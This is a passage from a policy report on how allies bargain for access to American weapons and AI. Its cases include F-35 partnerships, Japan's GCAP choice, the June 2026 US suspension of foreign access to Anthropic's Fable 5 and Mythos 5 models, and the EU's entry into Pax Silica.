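The highest-paying partner threatened to leave just before a large order and won a way to adapt the aircraft to its own needs, but not control of the underlying software. Israel was not one of the eight partners, yet it negotiated the right to fit its own electronic warfare and communications systems. Formal rank seems to have mattered less than how hard a country pressed and how much Washington wanted to please it. An ally negotiating over AGI might do better to specify what it can run and modify than to pay for a more senior title.

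### Turkey's removal and the doubts since 2025

Turkey was a level 3 partner that planned to buy 100 aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 parts. It also bought the Russian S-400 air defence system, despite repeated American warnings that Russia could use the system to gather information on the F-35. The first S-400 components arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the White House announced that it was removing Turkey from the programme. Turkey, which had paid for aircraft it never received, called the decision unilateral and contrary to the spirit of the alliance.

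Making F-35 parts gave Turkey less protection than it might have hoped. The Pentagon estimated that moving production elsewhere would cost $500 million to $600 million, and some Turkish parts continued to arrive for about three years, so replacing Turkey was inconvenient but manageable. Turkey put more effort into its own fighter, the KAAN, which first flew in February 2024. In October 2025 it also ordered 20 Eurofighter Typhoons from Britain. The early KAAN aircraft use American engines, however, so they too depend on American export licences.

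Washington gave Turkey clear warning before dropping it from the F-35 program, but the case shows that membership came with an unwritten condition about whom else a partner could buy from. An AGI project would probably have a similar condition about Chinese chips or models.

In 2025 countries that had done nothing of the kind also began to worry. In March the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and Trump said America might sell allies a weaker version of its next fighter because "someday, maybe they're not our allies". Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, ordered a review of the plan to buy 88 F-35s. Portugal's defence minister questioned whether his country should buy the aircraft, and the chair of the Danish parliament's defence committee said he regretted Denmark's choice. The Pentagon denied rumours of a "kill switch", but the United States could weaken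 an allied fleet without one by withholding the American parts and data it depends on.

Most countries that already used the F-35 kept buying it. Britain announced an order for 12 more in June 2025, and Denmark decided in October to add 16, during a dispute with Washington over Greenland. Both already had the training, bases and maintenance for the aircraft, and no European manufacturer offered a stealth fighter. Spain, which had no F-35s, ruled them out in the summer of 2025. Canada took a middle course in July 2026 by becoming an observer in the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme. *New British prime minister gains early defense win* (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026) describes Canada's move as part of a wider push by allies to rely less on American weapons. Observer status costs nothing, and Canada could join more formally later.

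This pattern suggests that distrust alone rarely makes an ally leave. Distrust has more effect on countries that have not yet committed, and on what committed countries buy next.

### Why Japan chose equal partners

The history behind Japan's decision began in the 1980s, when it wanted to design its own fighter but agreed under American pressure to develop one with the United States, based on the F-16. American companies received about 40 per cent of the work, and the US government withheld the source code for the flight controls, so Japanese engineers had to write their own. The resulting aircraft, the F-2, is one of the aircraft that the new fighter will replace. The United States also refused to sell Japan the F-22, then the best American fighter, because Congress had banned its export.

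FACTA's *日仏伊「次期戦闘機開発」に独合流／「35年運用開始」は遅延必至* (2026) recounts that when Japan began planning the F-2's replacement in 2018, it wanted a programme led by its own industry and centred on Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The defence ministry also required the freedom to modify and upgrade the aircraft. Lockheed Martin proposed a hybrid of its F-22 and F-35. Japan turned this down but in 2020 chose the company to help Mitsubishi with the design. That arrangement did not last, and in December 2022 Japan joined Britain and Italy in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP).

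Freedom to modify the aircraft was an important reason, since Japan expected the United States to limit access to software and Britain wanted the same freedom. FACTA also mentions the enormous cost of development and the need for advanced technology. In addition, the three countries were planning aircraft for about the same date, and an equal share would let Japanese engineers keep designing fighters.

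The Pentagon publicly supported GCAP on the day it was announced, and Japan still plans to buy 147 F-35s, so Japan's choice was only a limited break with Washington. Japan accepted dependence on the United States for the aircraft it needed soon and sought more control over the one it would need later. A government could do the same in AI by buying American models now and paying for a pooled effort meant to deliver in the 2030s, if it expects to have that long.

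Japan gave up the idea of leading its next fighter programme in order to get an equal share. Japan, Britain and Italy, the three founders, each hold one third, according to 楊 (2026), in *日英義次世代戰機開發聯盟擴大 加拿大正式加入*. An intergovernmental body, the GCAP International Government Organisation, manages the programme, and a joint company called Edgewing designs the aircraft. Japan also had to loosen its strict rules on arms exports because its partners count on foreign sales to lower the price.

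### The price of having no leader

Equal partners can let each other down too. In 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, accused Britain of not sharing its technology fully. Then Britain delayed its defence investment plan, and the partners had to keep engineers at work with a £686 million stopgap contract that ran out on 30 June 2026. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, reportedly threatened to call off a visit to Britain if it did not promise the money (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*). Britain eventually committed £8.6 billion over four years, more than the £6 billion expected, and on 3 July the partners signed an 18-month contract worth £4.6 billion.

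In late November, the newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported that Japan was considering a cut to its contribution to the programme's governing body (Καραϊωσηφίδης 2026, *Μείωση της χρηματοδοτικής συμμετοχής της στο μαχητικό 6ης γενιάς GCAP*). Takaichi's government plans to spend slightly less than 60 trillion yen on defence over the five years from 2027. That is well above the current plan's 43 trillion, but the defence ministry is thought to need 70 to 80 trillion. A smaller contribution to the programme could reduce Japan's industrial work and its influence over decisions. *Japan shrugs off GCAP delays, fast-tracks export rules for future warplane* (Chavez 2026) cites reports that the programme's costs have tripled.

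Germany's fighter project with France and Spain collapsed in 2026 because the partners could not agree on which company would lead, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Weighs Response to German Interest in GCAP Fighter Program* (2026). In October Chancellor Friedrich Merz told Takaichi that Germany was interested in cooperating on fighters. Britain was open to the idea, but the Japanese government feared that a fourth member would delay the first deliveries, planned for 2035. FACTA reports that Japanese defence officials also worry that Germany, with its strong arms industry, would reduce Japan's say.

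Italy's position in November was less clear. *Italy Opposes Germany's Participation in GCAP* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Rome was against German entry. A day later, Ziegler's *Italien unterstützt Deutschlands Einstieg in das gemeinsame Kampfjetprojekt mit Japan* (2026) reported that Italy had offered Germany observer status as a first step. Both reports could be true if Italy objects only to immediate full membership. Germany was still exploring its options at the end of the month, according to Shephard's *November crewed air roundup*.

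楊 notes that observers get limited access to classified information and have no vote. So even a programme that Japan joined as an equal now has a lower tier for latecomers. Middle powers pooling their AI efforts would face the same choice between admitting more members to spread the cost and keeping the group small enough to reach agreement. The Franco-German-Spanish failure also suggests that they should settle who leads the engineering before they spend much.

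### How AGI differs from a weapon

All these countries had time to develop their own capabilities. Britain needed nearly six years to go from its decision to a tested bomb, and almost twelve years passed between the McMahon Act and the 1958 agreement. GCAP is due to take 13 years from its announcement to its first deliveries, and Japan can fly F-35s in the meantime. If AI systems speed up AI research, a country that loses access to the leading models could fall further behind each month, and it might never be able to develop a capability that would earn it better terms. The terms it got when it joined would then matter much more than they did for Britain.

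The allies also knew what they were trying to build. By 1947 everyone had seen that an atomic bomb worked, and even a crude one could destroy a city, so Britain's first weapon had value even though American designs were far ahead. Nobody knows how useful a second-best AGI would be. It might do most of a country's economic work well but offer little protection against a rival's better system. But software is easier to copy than a plutonium plant or a jet engine. A country could catch up quickly if a developer published the weights of a strong model, a shortcut with no real equivalent for fighter aircraft.

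Allies could also lose American AI faster than they could lose the use of their F-35s. An air force cut off from American updates could keep flying its F-35s for a while as parts ran short and the threat data went out of date, but a hospital or ministry would lose an online AI model at once. In this respect, most current use of American AI is more exposed than the F-35 fleets that allies worry about.

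Some allies have more to bargain with than Turkey did. The United States could find new suppliers for Turkey's fuselage sections and landing gear within a few years, but it could not quickly replace ASML's chip-making machines or TSMC's factories. Britain's claim on Congolese uranium in the 1940s is a closer parallel. A scarce input helps only a government that is in a position to withhold it, and Britain traded its claim away when it needed American money.

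## The June 2026 suspension of American models for foreign users

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two new American AI models, and Anthropic switched the models off the same night. Allied governments were at most customers, and some were still negotiating to become customers.

### Nineteen days without the newest models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as one underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, refuses most requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 refuses fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

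At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the requirement applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

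Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. The immediate cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. According to an administration official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the government first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. The official thought the models might have to stay locked down for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

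The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos 5. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that these partners were more than 100 American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported method. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

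Most foreign customers probably lost little. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals and financial firms whose tools suddenly stopped working, but Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so they can't have built much on it. The organisations using Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in their own systems had more reason to complain. Helen Toner said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence at that moment.

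### Why the order covered allies

Export control law treats Americans and foreigners differently, even inside the United States. If a company in Ohio gives controlled technology to a Canadian employee there, the law treats that as an export. Christakis (2026), who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the administration wanted the models offline for everybody and used export controls because it had no other quick legal route. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. Christakis compares the order with American encryption policy in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely at home.

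This explains why the order named foreigners, but not why it treated Britain and China alike. One of the two legal provisions that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, says there is no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country. Lutnick could have tried a narrower order, but it might have made no difference at first, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality that evening.

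The department had two weeks to consider exemptions, but its letter of 26 June still left out allied organisations. The letter allowed a French engineer at an approved American power company to use Mythos 5, but not a French power company.

The legal basis is also in doubt. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export unless the technology or source code is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the order annulled. A court victory would give allied users some protection, though perhaps not for long, since Congress has been considering a bill that would explicitly let the department regulate remote access.

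Washington apparently did not consult its allies or even give them notice, and Christakis criticises it for this. European members of Anthropic's restricted programme lost access without warning and were given no date for its return, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, yet Britain had to ask for its access to be restored.

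### What allies asked for at Evian

Keir Starmer's government lobbied the White House for a British exemption over the weekend after the order, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that administration officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the restriction for the whole world, and they did so for Fable 5. The European Commission asked for equal treatment. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

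At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 15 June, several delegations discussed a broader proposal with American officials, mainly Lutnick. It would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) attributes this to three diplomatic sources, one of whom said that the partners could be countries or companies. Exempting a whole country would come close to guaranteeing an ally access, but if Washington approved companies one by one, it could favour some of the ally's firms over others and drop any of them later.

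Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host of the summit, pursued the idea on 17 June with the other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The American reply was noncommittal, with a White House official telling reporters that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and would keep addressing the security concerns (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Diplomats did not expect the summit to issue a statement on the scheme. Nine days later, Lutnick used the term "trusted partners" to refer to American organisations.

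These governments asked only for access, and in the short term they wanted to be on the list of approved users. None is known to have used the dispute to ask for a share in an American project or a vote on future releases.

Macron said France would not buy the American companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). But he was asking for the same companies' models that week, so the threat was not very credible as long as France had no equally good alternative. Canada's Mark Carney was milder. He said "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026), but he thought it would be wrong not to diversify afterwards.

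### Project Glasswing and the wait for Mythos

European governments were trying to get Mythos well before the order. In April Anthropic announced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, but kept it off general sale because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first members found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Most members are companies and nonprofits that run critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software.

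| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more, in over 15 countries, subject to security requirements |
| 9 June | A small number of members get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | All users lose Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | More than 100 American organisations get permission to use Mythos 5 again |
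| 10 September | The European Union's cybersecurity agency is testing Mythos 5 |

Britain was among the handful of countries that could evaluate Mythos at first, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). The June expansion of access included NATO and the South Korean company Samsung, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by 9to5Mac.

Accounts conflict on whether the European Union had gained access to Anthropic's latest models before the June suspension. The Irish Times wrote that the Commission had recently gained access. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Rose and colleagues wrote on 16 June that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos. Anthropic may have agreed to give ENISA access but not yet provided it.

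On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to extend access to Mythos 5 to its other American and international partners. European frustration over this continued into the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Stanciuc described allies demanding access while building their own defence AI, but expected the official summit to barely mention the subject. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had the model. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

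BDM puts the length of the negotiations at five months, so they began around April, roughly two months before the order. Washington was therefore not the only cause of the delay. Anthropic had its own rules about whom to admit and had begun with a small group, so an ally that wanted Mythos had to satisfy the company and, from June, the US government as well. A treaty with Washington would remove only the government's restriction.

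The delay also used up part of the head start that Glasswing was meant to provide. On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. By the time ENISA was testing Mythos 5, more than three of those months had passed.

### Was it a "kill switch"?

In European politics, "kill switch" has come to mean Washington's power to cut another country off from technology it relies on. French politicians from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left treated the June order as proof of this power. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, said the order was "inaugurating an era" in which the United States uses its AI as a weapon against traditional allies (Osmonbekov 2026, *‘Making China the elephant in the room’*).

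Nick Reiners (2026) calls these fears overblown in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He thinks the administration reacted hastily to an alleged security flaw and used the only tool it had. He argues that if it wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so with less damage to some of America's most profitable companies.

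The evidence from June favours Reiners on intent. A government using access as leverage would normally ask for something in return, and Washington is not known to have asked Britain or the EU for anything. It made its demands of Anthropic, whose commitments on 30 June included giving the US government earlier access to new models, assigning staff to work with government testers, and providing computing power for the testers' research.

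Christakis goes further and argues that the order affected American users exactly as it affected everyone else, which was true of the public but less true of institutions. The Irish Times reported that the Pentagon and other American agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models after the order. Constantin found that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, had kept Mythos Preview. The administration may not have intended to favour Americans, but it did so once it started making exceptions.

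Allies also can't take much reassurance from the cut-off being accidental. If Washington cut countries off to punish them, a loyal ally could protect itself by avoiding quarrels. Britain had no quarrel with Washington over Anthropic, and its closeness to the United States did not get it an exemption. The formula from the first section depends on *p*, the chance that access lasts, and a hasty security decision can end access as surely as coercion can. An accidental cut-off is an easier problem to fix, though, because a government that didn't mean to cut off its allies has little reason to refuse them advance notice or a standing exemption next time.

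### Tighter or looser since July?

Reiners overstated the case when he wrote in October that American controls on frontier models "have only tightened" since the G7 summit. The report he links to in support is about the original order and dates from 13 June, two days before the summit opened. Since then the department has lifted that order, Fable 5 has gone back on sale worldwide, and ENISA has gained access to models from two American developers.

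Government influence over new releases has grown in the meantime. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to this under pressure and did not want it to become "the long-term default". The first users were apparently all American companies, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) pointed out at the time that the OpenAI case makes it hard to attribute the June order to the administration's long-running quarrel with Anthropic.

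In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for reviewing frontier models before release but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Because the framework is unpublished, allied governments cannot check whether it gives them a place in the queue or how long they might wait.

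Allies are now less likely than in mid-June to lose a model they already use, but more likely to get the next one late. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to an office that uses AI to draft letters. It matters much more to a cyber defence agency, and it could matter enormously if the product were AGI and each model helped to build its successor.

Reiners thinks Washington should guarantee Europeans access. The EU asked for such a guarantee when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, but did not get one. *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) suggests that European buyers instead write protections into their contracts, including continued access, penalties for interruptions, and fallback access to essential assets if a supplier withdraws its service. The paper concedes that customers have much less leverage when a government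 acts on security grounds. In June, a penalty clause would have cost Anthropic money without changing Lutnick's mind. A fallback could have kept a service running, but only if the customer already had a working model that Washington could not switch off.

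## Pax Silica and the guarantees the European Union did not get

The European Union joined Pax Silica on 23 June 2026, eleven days after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic and while Fable 5 was still offline. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. The June order had shown that the EU lacked an access guarantee. The EU asked for one before joining Pax Silica, but joined without it.

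### Who belongs and what they signed

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American technology think tank, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined alongside the EU, according to RANE (2026).

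The declaration that members sign fits on two pages. It has no budget, voting rule, secretariat or procedure for settling disputes. Members say they intend to work together on supply-chain projects, tighten the screening of foreign investment, resist dumping and protect sensitive technology. At least two versions of the text exist. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* printed the original from December 2025, and the Lithuanian government later posted a milder *Pax Silica Declaration*.

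| Subject | December 2025 version | Version posted by Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| American leadership | Recalls Trump's call for the United States to lead a new economic diplomacy | No mention of Trump |
| Dependence | Reduce "coercive dependencies" | Reduce "excessive dependencies" |
| Sensitive technology | Coordinate enforcement to keep it from "countries or entities of concern" | Cooperate on enforcement, with no reference to such countries |
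| Networks and data centres | Build "only trusted" ones, free from the control of countries of concern | Build "trusted" ones |
| Access to technology | "Endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" | The same words |

It is unclear which version the EU signed. The later wording is easier to accept for a government that does not want to side openly against China, but the line on access, which matters most here, is the same in both. The word "endeavor" commits members only to trying, and the text does not define "trusted partners." The phrase did little for Europeans. When Lutnick restored Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" three days after the EU joined, all of them were American.

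### What the United States has put in

The American contribution so far consists mostly of plans. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records that Congress had appropriated any of the money or the department had spent it.

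The department also invited bids for a system to verify cargo, beginning in Panama, and described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. Helberg had presented a related platform, Pax Pass, at the June summit as a service for members that ship valuable AI components through Panama, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026).

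Some members have taken on larger obligations than those in the declaration. The Philippines agreed to develop an industrial and data hub the size of about 3,000 football fields at New Clark City. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the government estimates the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, and that opponents say it could displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. More than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose it, and tens of thousands of people have protested. A government that wanted to host compute for an American AGI project could face similar opposition, even if its diplomats were satisfied with the terms.

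### The AI Opportunity Statement and the export programme

Two other American offers date from the same months and are easy to confuse with Pax Silica. The first is the AI Opportunity Statement of June 2026, which 35 countries had signed by August. Japan's foreign ministry has published the text under the title *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is mainly about policy and contains no guarantee of access. Signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, cross-border venture capital and more access to compute, and will explore exporting AI systems jointly to other countries. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The text is vaguer, and a government with strict rules could sign it and maintain that those rules promote innovation.

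The second, the American AI Exports Program, is a sales programme. Groups of companies assemble "full-stack" packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular industries, and the US government chooses which to support. Companies had submitted 78 applications when the window closed, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In February the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) advertised the American offer to allies as "sovereign AI technologies". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told governments there that they could have infrastructure, data and models "within your borders, under your control". How much control a buyer has depends on whether it gets the model weights or only customer access and a local data centre.

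### How the EU joined

Finland and some other member states had signed up to Pax Silica on their own before the EU did, which worried France. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, France and others wanted the Commission to spell out how the Council, where national governments sit, would steer European participation, and how Pax Silica fitted with the G7's work. They also wanted firmer language on European unity, because some feared that the United States would try to divide the member states.

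The Commission answered with a written statement to the Council, in which it promised to report regularly and seek guidance. It also declared that the initiative was not legally binding and did not affect the EU's regulatory autonomy, export controls or screening of foreign investment. The member states' ambassadors authorised it to join in early June. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the EU for joining without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. The title is legally overstated, since the declaration binds nobody, but the complaint about scrutiny is valid.

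Export controls were the most delicate subject. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) described the initiative as a way to coordinate them against China, and ASML, whose machines China badly wants, is based in the EU. The EU received an informal assurance that members need not copy American chip controls. Both versions of the declaration are compatible with this, since they refer to enforcing "our respective policies". But nobody signed the assurance, and a later administration could ask for more.

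On access, the Commission told the Council that it was joining on the understanding that a joint EU-US statement of August 2025 already guaranteed Europe's supply of advanced chips. It would ask Washington to confirm this, "without any export restrictions". But in the 2025 statement the United States promised only to try to facilitate chip exports, once the EU had adopted security requirements in line with American ones. This was another promise to try, with a condition close to the one that the informal assurance was meant to remove. The statement also did not cover access to models.

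Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, asked for guaranteed access to both chips and models, but Washington did not agree. On 24 June, the day after the EU joined, Viola still described European sovereignty policy as a search for trusted cooperation with the United States. *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports his warning that American limits on frontier models could make Europe more defensive, by feeding the fear that critical technology could be "switched on and off" by others. The next month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent American diplomats talking points for countering "kill switch" talk, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, though an access guarantee would have been a better answer to Viola.

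### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

On the day the EU joined, Helberg argued in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that countries are wrong to want their own AI systems. The essay is aimed at the United Nations, which has encouraged every country to secure a minimum of its own computing, data and models, but the argument also applies to Europe's plans.

Helberg starts from the familiar Silicon Valley idea that a company copying an existing product enters a crowded market where its profit margins shrink towards zero, while a company that creates something new has no competitors and keeps the profits. He argues that if forty governments each pay for a national cloud and a national model, they will get forty undersized copies of last year's technology, which he calls "synchronized mediocrity". He wants countries to aim instead for "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create what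 does not yet exist, by building on technology from trusted partners. His example is 5G, where the United States had no company making the core equipment for mobile networks, so it bought from allies and concentrated on the cloud services, software and AI that run over those networks.

The economic half of this argument is hard to dismiss. A medium-sized country probably can't train a frontier model that pays for itself, and it may well get more from using a good foreign model than from owning a poor domestic one. Europeans replied that the essay ignores why Europe wants sovereignty. They worry less about profit margins than about someone in Washington cutting them off. Consensus Drift's newsletter essay *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* agrees with Helberg that self-sufficiency is folly, but similarly objects that governments build infrastructure that may never make a profit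 because it gives them continuity, legal control, bargaining power and a fallback.

The 5G example also supports Helberg's argument less than it seems to. The United States could rely on Nordic equipment makers because there was more than one, and because neither Finland nor Sweden could bully it. It also worked hard to keep out Huawei, the Chinese supplier it did not trust. A European government that refuses to depend on a single foreign power for AI is applying much the same caution.

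Helberg dismisses a national model because it "will be obsolete within the year". That would be a good reason not to sell one, but last year's model could still keep a tax office or a hospital running in an emergency. Having even this modest fallback could make Europeans more willing to depend on American AI for everything else.

Kratsios promised allies sovereignty, while Helberg called it a trap. Consensus Drift points out that neither says what assurance a partner has that the United States will not withdraw the technology. The essay calls for commitments that outlast elections, but it would let Washington stop supplying a country that became an adversary or used the technology against American interests. Most allies could probably accept that exception if they helped decide when it applied. If Washington alone had decided, the Commerce Department could have used the exception to justify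 the June order.

### The letter about choosing sides

In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported that the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not belong to both its AI coalition and a rival one. The rival was a Chinese-led framework, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). The State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). The draft treats membership as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives". It is not clear that the department ever sent it.

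If it did, the wording could matter to allies who have no interest in joining anything Chinese. A joint European and Japanese effort to build frontier models would duplicate American work, and Helberg had used the same word in his essay two months earlier, when he mocked governments for thinking that "independence requires duplication". An American official who wanted to discourage such an effort could quote the letter. The narrower reading is still more likely, because every report of the draft presents it as a response to China, and the statement its addressees had signed favours joint research and innovation in trusted models, both open and closed.

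The penalty in the draft is exclusion from the coalition. An ally would lose very little by being excluded, because the coalition has delivered little so far. Losing American chips would hurt far more, and the United States could restrict chip exports under its export control laws without any letter. Allies planning a pooled effort therefore need to know whether Washington would sell chips to that effort, and the draft does not settle that.

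### What joining shows

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy for middle powers, reads membership of Pax Silica as a signal of intent that commits members to little. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, sees one-sided dependence. The two readings are compatible. Signing cost the EU no money and created no binding obligations, so it is weak evidence of what the EU would accept if it had to spend billions of euros or give up its own frontier programme. Europe also relied on American chips and models as much after signing as before.

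The deal is less one-sided than that underlying dependence. The EU did not promise to match American export controls, which is probably what Washington most wants from it, and Washington did not promise access. In Morrow's terms, the two sides did not exchange autonomy for security. They put off that bargaining and may have to return to it if the product is AGI.

The ambassadors had approved membership before the June order, so the cut-off did not push the EU into joining. But the Commission could have delayed signing until EU citizens were allowed to use Fable 5 again, and it chose not to. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented signing as a source of new opportunities for European business.

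The negotiations also give a first indication of the EU's minimum terms. The member states insisted on regulatory autonomy, their own export controls and a role for the Council before they would let the Commission sign. The EU also requested guaranteed access but did without it. These priorities make sense for a declaration that can be ignored, but the EU might well reverse them for a project that required Europe to give up its alternatives.

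European unity has been harder to protect. On 15 November the United States signed a further agreement in San Francisco with the other six founders of Pax Silica and with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. It set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and the security of technology. Maxwell reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days. The EU was not among the signatories or those expected to join them. If the three countries do sign without it, the United States will be dealing separately with Germany, Europe's largest economy, and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, which would bear out France's worry.

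## The European Union's programme for its own AI capacity

The EU's search for strategic autonomy began with armed forces. In 1998, after the war in Bosnia had shown how much Europeans relied on American air power, France and Britain declared at Saint-Malo that the EU needed "the capacity for autonomous action". EU leaders used the phrase "strategic autonomy" for the arms industry in 2013 and for foreign policy as a whole in 2016. Shortages of masks and chips during the pandemic, and then the loss of Russian gas, led them to apply the idea to supply chains. By then the Commission was also speaking of "technological sovereignty", and it had Chinese suppliers in mind at least as often as American ones.

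In 2025 the United States became the main worry. Trump announced tariffs on European goods in April, and in July the EU accepted a rate of 15 per cent on most of its exports. In January 2026, while demanding that Denmark hand over Greenland, he threatened more tariffs on eight European countries, six of them EU members, that had sent soldiers there. He dropped the threat within days, but he had also said that the United States might not defend NATO allies that spent too little on defence.

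Technology was part of these quarrels early on. *Get over your X*, a European Council on Foreign Relations plan for escaping American technology, reports that during talks about minerals, American officials threatened to cut off Ukraine's Starlink satellite internet. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services after Washington imposed sanctions.

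### The package of 3 June 2026

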